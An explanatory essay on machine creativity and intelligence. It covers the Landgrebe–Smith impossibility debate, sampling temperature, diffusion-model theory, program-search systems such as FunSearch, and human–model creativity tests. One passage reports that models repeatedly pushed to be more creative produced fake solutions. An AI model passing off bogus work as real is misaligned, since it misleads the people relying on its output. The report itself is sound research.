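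Landgrebe and Smith reply that their book does not contain the argument Simon attacks, and they agree that the argument fails as he states it. But they still rely on a contrast between how people and machines cope. In the 2026 essay they write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence. The introduction to their popular article *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics* attributes to them the view that flexible heuristics let people act on the world without describing it exhaustively. That is close to Simon's own account of how people cope. If people can act well without a complete model, Landgrebe and Smith need a separate reason why machines cannot.

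Simon also separates copying an individual from making another thing of the same type. Forecasting which houses a hurricane will hit requires a model of that particular hurricane, and small errors can ruin the forecast. A realistic simulation only needs a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. Similarly, a program might still have human-level intelligence if it could not predict what Simon himself would choose, or even if it did not behave exactly as people do. He compares it to the SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler that hip-hop producers used to make music, though it could not reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing.

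Landgrebe and Smith argue in a 2026 essay that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of the open world around it, so it would still have the problem of forecasting that world. That is true, but the original brain has the same problem. If a person can be intelligent without solving it, an exact simulation of her brain could respond to the world as intelligently as she does.

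### Has anyone proved that the models are impossible?

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, thinks Landgrebe and Smith's book confuses two meanings of "cannot". In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) accepts that known methods may be unable to model complex systems fully, but he finds no proof that every possible method must fail. Turing's work led to a proof of this kind, that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from the existence of an intelligent machine. To rule out a future revolution in mathematics, they appeal partly to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

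Rapaport also argues that machines do not need perfect models. The sensible test for a self-driving car is whether it has fewer serious accidents than people do, and a car could pass that test without being completely safe. He adds that leaving details out of a model may be necessary for acting. For example, a description of every atom of gas in her balloon would not help a balloonist.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never demanded perfection. They are partly right, because their book calls a model "adequate" if it meets the requirements of a particular purpose, and some purposes allow rough approximations. But this definition makes a general conclusion harder to reach. Some requirements are easy to meet and others are very hard, so showing that no adequate model is possible for one purpose does not show that none is possible for the others.

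Saba is more sympathetic. He calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI, although he expected it to discuss the frame problem. But he says that "never" is a very long time and that someone may discover the mathematics that minds require. He also objects that people can build systems they cannot model. A programmer can write a program that changes its own instructions as it runs, and an ordinary computer can run it, even though no general method can predict what all such programs will do. Similarly, developers of language models know every arithmetic step that a trained model performs, but they usually have to run it to find out what it will write. They also did not need a complete theory of language to build it.

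The second edition has a new chapter on the limits of physics. The 2026 essay draws on it to answer another objection, that a computer could simulate a brain because brains are physical and a computer could in principle simulate any finite physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that computers could simulate any such system, but Landgrebe and Smith point out that this is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that simulating a brain particle by particle would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will do it. But they also say they are not claiming that a complex system's behaviour is "uncomputable once known", only that people cannot obtain the model. This is a much weaker claim than Lucas's, because a program as intelligent as a person might still exist in the mathematical sense, even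 if nobody could find it.

A well-known theorem shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function of this kind. But it doesn't show that training will fail either.

The second edition also discusses practical know-how, and its authors' view of it is close to Dreyfus's. In the 2026 essay they say that this kind of intelligence works below consciousness and that "no pertinent training data could ever be made available" for it. Written instructions leave out much of what a cyclist's body does to keep her balance, but sensors can record some of it, and a robot can produce its own data by trying, falling and trying again, much as a child does. The authors would need to explain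 why none of these data could be enough.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that high test scores don't show general intelligence. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models had scored around 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI, which makes some of those models, said it would stop reporting results on it. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that the answers had been in their training data. Such leaks inflate scores, while some of the flaws lower them by making tests reject correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but are not evidence for their own thesis that it is impossible.

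### The difference between having no exact model and being unable to do the task

If nobody ever has an exact model of a human brain, nobody will be able to live on as a perfect software copy, but machines might still be able to write a good novel or win a negotiation. To show that they cannot, a critic would have to say how well a machine must do the task and then prove that no program could do it that well.

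Landgrebe and Smith themselves use the weather forecast as an example of a partial emulation of a complex system in *Why machines do not understand* (2023). Nobody can model the atmosphere exactly, but a computer forecast is a better guide to tomorrow's weather than looking at the sky. Creative work often tolerates even larger errors. A songwriter doesn't need to predict how each listener will react, and she can throw away nine melodies and keep the tenth. A pilot in an unfamiliar emergency has less room for error, because one bad response may be fatal.

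Landgrebe and Smith left creativity out of their book because they found the topic too difficult to treat conclusively. They have since argued that the output of machine learning cannot be genuinely creative because the people who built the system are responsible for it. That argument is about who deserves the credit, so it concerns ontological creativity and not the quality of the product. They accept that AlphaGo plays Go better than people but deny that it is intelligent. So even on their view, a machine without intelligence can beat people at a demanding task, and it might come to dominate them without ever being their equal in general. Even if they are right about intelligence, their argument gives little support to the claim that creativity gives people a lasting advantage. Someone who hopes to beat a machine by doing something new still has to find out how that particular machine responds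 to it.

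## How can a program produce something its makers and its data did not contain?

No proof rules out a creative program, and in practice new outputs come from random draws, from imperfect learning, and from systems that test many attempts and build on the best ones. A trained model can therefore produce something that neither its programmers nor its data contained, even though it applies fixed rules to numbers it got from existing texts or pictures.

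### Random draws and temperature

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A program turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each score z by the temperature T, taking the exponential, and dividing by the total:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …]

Suppose a story has reached the words "She opened the drawer and found a", and only three words can follow. The model gives "letter" a score of 2, "spoon" 1 and "thundercloud" 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "letter" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 67%. Other temperatures give different probabilities from the same scores (rounding makes two of the rows add up to 101%):

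| Temperature | letter | spoon | thundercloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

A program can easily produce new text by drawing tokens at random. Three options at each of 20 positions allow about 3.5 billion different passages, and a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. Most long outputs are therefore new, though not necessarily good.

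Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes "thundercloud" about twelve times as likely. It does the same for any other word with a score of 0, including one that would make the sentence ungrammatical. Temperature cannot separate a surprising word that improves the story from one that ruins it, because it acts only on the scores and never changes their order. Mistakes also add up over a passage. If the lowest-scoring word were always a mistake, a 20-word passage would have a 73% chance of containing no mistakes at T = 0.5, but less than a 2% chance at T = 2.

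Any value has to come from the scores or from someone who chooses among the drafts. The scores can help even after an odd draw. Once "thundercloud" is in the text, a well-trained model will give higher scores to words that make sense of it, perhaps by making the drawer's owner a retired weather god. If the continuation links the two ideas, this is combinational creativity in Boden's sense. But later training can make the scores so uneven that repeated draws give much the same idea, which is one form of mode collapse.

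### Why a perfect image generator would only copy

Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, can produce new pictures even though their training task, removing noise from pictures, rewards copying. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe what a model that learned this task perfectly would do. Given a noisy picture, it would calculate how likely each training picture is to be the original and move the noisy picture towards each one in proportion to that likelihood. As the picture got closer to one training picture, that one would become more likely to be the original, so the model would move the picture closer still, until it was an exact copy.

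Suppose a diffusion model's "pictures" are single numbers, and its training set is just −1 and +1. If the noisy number is 0.2 and the noise has a variance of 1, a perfect model gives +1 a 60% chance of being the original. If the number is still 0.2 when the variance has fallen to 0.1, the chance is 98%. By the end, every number above zero has moved to +1 and every number below zero to −1. A diffusion model can therefore make something new only by failing at its training task, and it has to fail in a way that still gives sensible pictures.

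Kamb and Ganguli, two physicists at Stanford University, traced the useful failure to two restrictions on convolutional networks, which process an image through small windows. One is locality, which means that the change to a pixel at each step depends only on the pixels near it. The other is equivariance, which means that the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. With both restrictions, each part of the new picture can move towards a patch from a different training picture. Only nearby patches have to roughly agree, because they overlap. The finished picture is a mosaic of training patches and can differ greatly from every training picture.

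In the simplest case, the training set has two pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect model could produce only those two. A model with windows of three by three pixels can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the window around it. It can produce a thick black band on white, because a black pixel at the edge of the band has six black pixels in its window and three white ones. It can't produce a lone black dot on white, because eight of the nine pixels in the dot's window are white. The number of pictures the model can produce grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

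Kamb and Ganguli wrote the theory as a set of equations that needs no trained network, then gave the equations and real networks the same starting noise. They compared the resulting images using r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. For the best-matched network on each of four collections of small images (digits, clothes, faces and assorted objects), the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96. Predicting individual pictures this closely is a strong result, even though the researchers took one setting, the window size at each stage, from the trained networks.

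The theory also explains some typical mistakes. The networks trained on clothes sometimes produced pictures of trousers with three legs, and so did the equations. Late in the process the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture doesn't depend on how many legs there are elsewhere.

Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. The unmodified theory predicted the output of one such model with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the assumption that the model only copies. Often the model made a coherent object where the theory predicted a similar but muddled mosaic. Finn, Keller and colleagues extended the theory to attention in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (2025), and predicted that attention would make whole pictures more consistent. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover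 Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), the physicist Giulio Biroli said Kamb and Ganguli's work was very important but "not the whole story". Language models, for example, do not rely on locality and equivariance.

### The Google result reported in July 2026

In July 2026 the design magazine Creative Bloq said Google claimed to have proved mathematically that image generators invent new images (*Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?*). The primary source is Zhengdao Chen's Google Research post of 15 July, *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (2026). It summarises Chen's paper *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, first released in 2025 and presented at a conference in 2026.

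Chen uses the example with −1 and +1. A perfect model must switch suddenly at zero from pulling numbers left to pulling them right. Neural networks tend to learn a gentler slope instead, especially when developers penalise large numbers inside the network. This weakens the pull near the middle, so some noisy numbers end up between the two training points. For instance, if the gentler slope covers the middle half of the gap when a number is at 0.2, Chen's formula takes that number to a final value of 0.4, which was not in the training set.

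A new picture can lie between the training photographs and still be realistic, even though averaging two cat photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure. Chen's explanation is that realistic pictures occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel patterns. Smoothing weakens the pull towards individual training pictures along that surface, but it hardly weakens the pull towards the surface itself.

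The proofs cover much less than the magazine's opening suggests. They deal mainly with very simple networks and training data spread evenly along a straight line, though Chen's experiments also include simple curved surfaces. Chen calls the work "an initial effort". Creative Bloq's writer, Tom May, objected that finding a point between two pictures is not the same as having something to say. His objection concerns ontological creativity, and it would apply equally if the proofs covered every commercial image generator.

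Researchers still disagree about what produces the useful failure. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that locality comes from correlations between neighbouring pixels in the training pictures, not from the design of convolutional networks. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) tested how much the design matters by training variants of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The usual design made fairly realistic new faces. A variant in which each pixel depended on a wider area mostly copied the photographs, and one with a narrower area distorted them. Another variant made blurred faces even though its area was as wide as the usual design's.

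The data were the same each time, so they can't be the whole explanation, and neither can the size of the window. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if its design suits the kind of picture it has to make. In that sense, the model's makers contribute a general restriction to every new face, but not the face itself.

Patch mosaics show combinational creativity, since they join familiar parts in new arrangements. Filling the gaps between examples is closer to exploratory creativity, because the new pictures stay within the range of the examples. Neither mechanism gives a reason to expect transformational creativity, such as getting from Impressionist landscapes to Cubism.

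### Proposing, checking and trying again

A system can also generate many attempts, test them, and use the best ones to start the next round. The tests give it a way to tell good surprises from bad ones, which temperature does not.

One of the first successes was on a mathematical problem that resembles the card game Set. Each card in the game has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature comes in three versions. Three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection of cards without a set has 20 cards. Mathematicians have also asked how large such a collection can be if the cards have eight features, which gives 6,561 possible cards. Before 2023, the largest known collection had 496.

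Google DeepMind's FunSearch, announced in December 2023, found a collection of 512 cards. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes and colleagues in *Nature*, describes the system. Instead of listing cards, the language model wrote short programs that gave each card a priority. An ordinary program then went through the cards in that order, kept every card that didn't complete a set, and counted the result. The programs that led to the largest collections went back into the prompt as examples. Anyone can verify the answer by having a computer check 130,816 pairs, because any two cards determine the third that would complete a set.

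AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the same kind of loop on a wider range of programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to encryption software, describes the process roughly as follows:

1. A person writes instructions and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs.
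2. The system takes some programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator scores the changed programs.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the process returns to step 2.

The system also keeps programs that differ from one another, so that small variations on one early success don't take over. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits among the system's uses.

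Saving partial successes can greatly reduce the number of attempts a system needs. Suppose a good solution needs five improvements, and each proposal has a one in a thousand chance of making the next one. A system that had to make all five at once would succeed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If it can keep each improvement as it comes, it needs about 5,000 attempts on average. But this works only if each improvement raises the score by itself. If the five changes are useless until all of them are in place, the evaluator's scores won't guide the system toward them.

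The language model also matters, because it makes useful changes far more often than random edits to the code would. But it doesn't have to be proprietary. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat the results Google DeepMind reported for AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmark problems. The comparison relied on those reported scores, so the two systems may not have had the same computing power.

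People still choose the problem and write the evaluator in this process, which can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. But the collection of 512 cards was not in the training data, since nobody had found one before, and no user suggested it. By the product definition, it is a good candidate for machine creativity.

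This is exploratory creativity, because the rules of the game and the aim stayed the same throughout. Such a search could still find a program that breaks a convention all the human experts had followed, and some people would call that transformational. But the loop as AlphaEvolve runs it doesn't replace its own evaluator, so it cannot switch to a more interesting aim. The search also works only when its results can be scored. Checking pairs of cards is quick and exact, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a poem is good.

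### Planning a punchline before the setup

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, argue that learning to predict one token at a time prepares a model poorly for producing ideas that need planning. Their example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever invents it has to think of "sneakers" before choosing shoes and spies, although the word comes last. In ordinary training, the model is given the setup and predicts the punchline, so it gets little practice in choosing a setup to fit a punchline.

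The researchers built artificial tasks to test this without having to judge jokes. In one, each "parent" has several "children", and the model sees examples that name two children followed by the parent they share. It then has to produce new triples of the same kind. Like "sneakers", the parent connects the other two but comes last. In other tasks, the model has to produce triangles in a network of links, or scrambled lists of links that form a circle or a line. The researchers linked the parent and triangle tasks to combinational creativity and the scrambled lists to exploratory creativity, and left out transformational creativity.

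The score was the share of outputs that were correct, absent from the training data and different from each other. If 30 of 100 outputs were correct and new, but 10 were repeats, the score would be 0.2. On all four tasks, a small Gemma model from Google scored higher and copied less when the researchers trained it to predict several tokens at once. They also put a random string in front of each training example. Given a new random string, a model could give varied answers even if it always chose the most likely next token. This worked about as well as temperature sampling and sometimes better, perhaps because the model could work from one idea from the start instead of keeping several open.

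These results support a limited version of the performance claim. The researchers describe next-word training as inefficient with data, not as unable to learn such tasks. The Gemma model they tested had only two billion adjustable numbers. They also note that the difficulty disappears if the parent comes first. A current model that writes notes before it answers can use that order, but only for plans it can put into words. For example, it can list words with two meanings and then build a joke around one of them.

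Some models already write many tokens together. In June 2026 Google released DiffusionGemma, which starts with 256 random tokens and refines them together over several passes. It runs up to four times as fast as comparable models, but in Google's own tests it did worse than a Gemma 4 model of the same size on every quality measure (The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*). Those tests covered subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, so they don't show whether it is better at planning a joke.

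### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, published an argument in November 2025 that language models face a mathematical limit. Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* reports that he places it between the levels of amateurs and professionals. The argument treats creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty. If a word's probability p measures how well it fits, and 1 − p measures how new it is, then its creativity is:

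p × (1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)²

A square is never negative, so the result cannot exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is 0.5. Something completely new and completely effective would score 1. The algebra is correct, but the argument holds only if p and 1 − p measure what they are supposed to measure.

Probability is a poor measure of fit. If "sofa" and "couch" suit a sentence equally well and no other word does, each might get a probability of 0.5. If "couch" didn't exist, "sofa" would get 1, although it would fit no better. The formula also makes it impossible for anything to be both very new and very fitting, a combination critics often admire in a great line. Suppose a model gives the perfect last word of a poem a probability of 1%. The formula scores that word at about 0.01 even if a human poet wrote it, so this limit can't show that people have an advantage.

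The formula gives even stranger results for whole works. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about one in a million. Its novelty would be almost 1 and its fitness almost 0, so its creativity score would be close to 0, however good the sentence was. Averaging the scores of the individual tokens avoids this problem, but that average would not measure the creativity of a novel's plot.

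In systems that search and check, fitness doesn't depend on p. If one proposal in a thousand passes a reliable test, the formula gives that proposal a score of about 0.001, even though passing the test shows that it works. The 512 cards that FunSearch found contain no set, however unlikely the program that produced them was.

The argument is more reasonable as a description of a single draw that nobody checks. Unlikely words are often unlikely because they are wrong, so a model that avoids the obvious ones is more likely to make mistakes. Experiments have to measure how quickly quality falls as novelty rises, and *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* (Dolan, 2025) describes Cropley's work as a theoretical analysis. Cropley does not claim that the limit holds for all possible machines. He said in a University of South Australia press release (2025) that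 expert-level creativity would need a "new architecture" whose ideas were not tied to past statistical patterns. Adding a verifier already changes the system in a way that his formula leaves out, even if the language model stays the same.

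## How do people and models compare on tests of creativity and imagination?

Psychologists now give language models the same tests they have used for decades to measure people's creativity. A common one is the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a brick. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave it to 256 people and three chatbots. The chatbots did better on average, and some of the people's ideas were poor, but the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots'. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, compared GPT-4 with 151 people on three tests of divergent thinking. GPT-4 scored as more creative on all three, and its answers were more original and elaborate even after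 the researchers adjusted for how many answers each side gave.

The Alternative Uses Task relies on raters to judge how creative each answer is, and they often disagree, so several of the largest comparisons have used a test that a computer can score.

### How the Divergent Association Task works

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) measures divergent thinking with words only. Test-takers name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible in all their meanings and uses. Jay Olson developed it while a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, according to University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*.

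The DAT score is the average semantic distance over all pairs of words, times 100. Semantic distance is an estimate of how far apart two words are in meaning. A program called GloVe gives each word a long list of numbers, based on which words tend to occur near each other in a huge collection of text. Words that tend to appear near the same words, such as "cat" and "dog", get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

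Suppose someone names only three words, "cat", "dog" and "justice". The distances (invented here) are 0.30 between "cat" and "dog" and 0.90 between "justice" and each of the others. The average is 0.70, so the score is 70. Replacing "dog" with "thimble", which is 0.80 from "cat" and 0.85 from "justice", raises the average to 0.85 and the score to 85. In the real test, people name ten words, and the program normally uses the first seven valid ones, which make 21 pairs. The three spare words allow for spelling mistakes. Most people score between 50 and 100.

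Listing unrelated nouns is used to measure creativity because people who do well on it also tend to do well on other tests, including the Alternative Uses Task and puzzles in which people find a word linking several others. This evidence comes from people, so it doesn't establish whether the score means the same thing for a machine.

### The average person and the more creative half

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It compared DAT results from 100,000 people in five English-speaking countries, with equal numbers of men and women and of five age groups, with 500 attempts by each model. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, and Google's GeminiPro about the same. The researchers then added more models, released between January 2023 and June 2025, and several also beat the human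 average. But no model's average reached that of the top-scoring half of people, and the top tenth were further ahead still.

The claim that the more creative half of people beat every model is based on a comparison of two averages, and the researchers picked that half by its scores on the same test. If scores follow a bell curve, a model has to outscore about 79% of people to match the top half's average. At its highest temperature setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, better than 72% of the people. It therefore fell short of the top half's average but outscored about 44% of the people in that half. A fairer comparison might also have kept only the better half of each model's 500 answers. Users can make that kind of selection, because a program can score a thousand lists in moments.

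The human sample was also self-selected. Participants had heard of the study from the news, social media or friends and went to its website to take the test. People who seek out a creativity test may be better at it than most, in which case the models' lead over the average person would be larger than the study found.

The published article is more cautious than the preprint that Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2024) released under the same title. The preprint's summary said that language models could surpass people in "divergent association and creative writing". GPT-4 did surpass the average person in divergent association, but the claim about creative writing conflicted with one of the preprint's main results. The researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write haikus and film synopses, and used a measure similar to the DAT to calculate how far apart in meaning the words of each text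 were. The human texts scored higher than both models' texts. By 2026 the researchers were instead stressing the gap between the models and the highest-scoring people, and concluded that fears of AI replacing creative professionals "remain premature". Their evidence tells us little about professionals, since they did not know what jobs the 100,000 people had, and listing unrelated nouns is very different from professional creative work.

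A model's DAT score depends heavily on its settings and instructions. Raising GPT-4's temperature increased its scores, as did telling it to use words with different historical roots. Telling it to use opposites lowered its scores, because opposites such as "light" and "darkness" are close in meaning. GPT-4-turbo did clearly worse than the earlier GPT-4. A result for one version with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about what language models in general can do.

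### Equal averages and a wider human range

A second large study, *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026), compared about 10,000 people on four continents with some 200,000 model responses. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) reports that people and models both averaged about 79 on the DAT. People's scores ranged from around 35 to 95, while the models' scores ranged from about 70 to 85. The models' narrower range is surprising because there were twenty times as many model responses, and larger samples usually contain more extreme values. The models also used fewer different words and repeated one another's choices.

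Human scores ranged more widely because people gave both the best lists and the worst, though some of the worst may have come from participants who misread the instructions. Someone who needs one brilliant idea from a large group would care about the top of the range, while an employer choosing between a random person and a model for a routine task might care more about the bottom.

An earlier version from 2024, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, describes two attempts to make the models more creative. When the researchers told the models to take the test as if they were geniuses such as Leonardo da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs, the models' scores fell. Repeatedly telling the models to be more creative led them to produce fake solutions. Both attempts used models that are now at least two years old, and newer ones may respond differently.

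Shen told the HKU Bulletin that the equal averages made sense once he saw them, because language models learn from human data and so should score the same as people on average. If that were the whole explanation, all models trained on human text should score about the same.

### How models from 2026 do

The most recent large test, *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, October 2026), gave the DAT to 35 models from ten families, 700 times each. The models ranged from 14 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 2.4 trillion, and included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek's V4-pro. The comparison group was 26,585 people from 159 countries or regions, who averaged 80.9.

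Zhuo and colleagues fitted a curve relating a model's score to its size, with a separate adjustment for each family. The published coefficients imply the following family averages at the default temperature:

| Family | Models tested | Average DAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 1 | 83.5 |
| Mistral | 4 | 82.1 |
| Llama | 2 | 81.3 |
| People | – | 80.9 |
| ERNIE | 2 | 80.8 |
| Claude | 2 | 78.8 |
| GLM | 3 | 77.7 |
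| OpenAI's GPT models | 5 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen | 11 | 70.0 |
| Pythia | 3 | 61.8 |

Some family averages include old or small models. OpenAI's includes GPT-3.5-turbo as well as GPT-5.4, and Qwen's includes several models small enough to run on a laptop. But the two Claude models and the two DeepSeek models were all recent, and each pair still averaged less than people did. The highest-scoring family, Kimi, had only one model, Kimi 2.6, which would have outscored about 65% of the people tested if their scores followed a bell curve. A difference of a point or two probably means little, because small changes in the prompt can move a score that far.

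Larger models scored higher, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. The fitted curve levels off at roughly 100 billion parameters and then turns down. The downturn may not be real, because the researchers chose a type of curve that has to turn somewhere. They also had to rely on outside estimates of the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, though the pattern remained when they left those models out.

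In a second experiment, the same models wrote plot summaries of 250 real films from the title and year of release. Zhuo and colleagues scored the summaries by the distances between their words, and again found that increasing model size helped less and less. This is a poor test of invention, because a model can describe a film covered in its training data without inventing anything, and a good summary of a real film should be accurate.

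The levelling off doesn't show that models have reached a lasting limit. Size is only one of the things developers change, and they have little reason to train for the DAT. The researchers suggest that preference training may hold the larger models back. They also note that they could not test some of the most advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, because these were not publicly available. Still, the results don't support the expectation that models would be far ahead of the human average by 2026. On this test, the performance claim is true of only some models.

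### Does distance between words measure creativity?

Creativity requires value or fitness as well as novelty, and the DAT measures only novelty. The list "cat, thimble, justice" is varied but has no other merit. This matters less when people take the test, because nobody uses the ten words for anything and people who score well tend to do well on other tests too. But a measure that works for people can fail for machines, just as a strong grip can be a sign of health in an older patient but not in a steel clamp.

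Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, compared the DAT scores of 15 language models with those of a program that picked ten nouns at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database. The models were released between 2022 and 2025 and included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them beat the random program at any temperature. The researchers measured distance with SBERT, a newer method than GloVe, because GloVe can give rare words undeservedly high scores. Asking the same models to "maximize" their DAT score, instead of giving them the usual instructions, raised the scores of most model families.

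The random program isn't creative, so a high DAT score isn't enough to show that a machine is. A low score is also hard to interpret. A model might score lower than the random program because it follows the rule against specialised vocabulary and avoids rare words, while the program picks any word in the dictionary. These problems weaken the claim that GPT-4 is more creative than the average person and, equally, the claim that the top half of people are more creative than GPT-4.

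Nakajima and colleagues then changed the task to measure appropriateness as well as novelty. They gave the model a cue word and asked for ten nouns that were as different from each other as possible but still associated with the cue. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "relationship". They measured novelty by the average distance between the words in the list, as before, and appropriateness by how close the words were to the cue. A list of random nouns scores very well on novelty but very badly on appropriateness, while a list of the most obvious associations does the reverse.

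On average, every model's words were closer to the cue than random nouns were. Smaller and cheaper models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, tended to give more varied words, while larger ones tended to stay closer to the cue. The researchers ranked the models that passed the test of being closer to the cue than random nouns by novelty alone, and concluded that the smaller models were often the most creative. That conclusion depends on the ranking rule, which gives a model full credit for variety even if it barely passes the test, and no extra credit for fitting the cue better than it has to. The larger models had a slight edge on another of the researchers' measures, which scored how much better a model combined variety and fit to the cue than a simple mixture of random and obvious words would.

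The phrase "human-based evaluation" in the paper's subtitle refers mainly to the definition of creativity, which comes from research on people. The comparison with people was small, with 99 valid lists from eleven people in the authors' laboratory and personal networks. None was a native speaker of English, the language of the test, and the authors treat the comparison as exploratory. So the study gives good reason to distrust the DAT as a test of machines, but it doesn't show whether people or models are better at being both varied and fitting.

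Even the improved test's results depend on how a program represents meaning. Three of the methods that Nakajima and colleagues tried, including GloVe and SBERT, ranked the models in much the same order, but a fourth gave an order unrelated to the others. A cue word is also a much weaker requirement than those of real creative work. A story has to keep its characters consistent, build up to something and hold a reader's attention, and only readers can tell whether it does.

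### Combining shapes in the mind

Tests of imagination can be stricter, because some of them have right and wrong answers. In one puzzle, a person imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left so that its curved side is on top, and attaches a capital J to the middle of the bottom edge. The result looks like an umbrella. The psychologists Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah used puzzles like this one in 1989 to study how people handle mental images. Many researchers have thought that solving these puzzles requires forming a mental picture.

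McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave 60 such puzzles to people and language models. Twelve came from the 1989 study, and the researchers invented the other 48 so that they could not have been in the models' training data. One of the new puzzles builds a computer mouse out of an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D. The models got the instructions as text. The 100 people, recruited online, each listened to recordings of 15 puzzles, which they could replay, but they were not allowed to draw. Some of the final shapes could pass for several things, so the researchers scored answers on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong. They drew each shape and asked 376 other people how well each answer described it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The final score was the average of these ratings and the researchers' own.

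| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 2.97 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, making a picture at each step | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 2.53 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

"Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much text a model writes for itself before it answers. GPT-5 beat the average person at the highest setting and did much worse at the lowest. Tests of the same model can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether machines can imagine, depending on a setting that a news report might not mention.

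McCarty and Morales say that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the whole o3 family did significantly better than people, but the result for the standard o3 model doesn't meet their own threshold for significance. Researchers often call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time (a p-value below 0.05). If 18 independent comparisons each used that threshold, there would be about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. McCarty and Morales therefore divided 0.05 by 18 and required a p-value below 0.0028. The p-value for o3 was 0.0067. GPT-5, o3-Pro and Gemini 3 Pro all met the stricter threshold, so the main finding still holds.

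Another weakness in the scoring is that half of each score came from the researchers, who had designed the puzzles with particular objects in mind. They added their own ratings because the other raters gave high marks to answers that merely repeated the instructions, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d. This was reasonable, but experts who had not designed the puzzles would have been a better choice.

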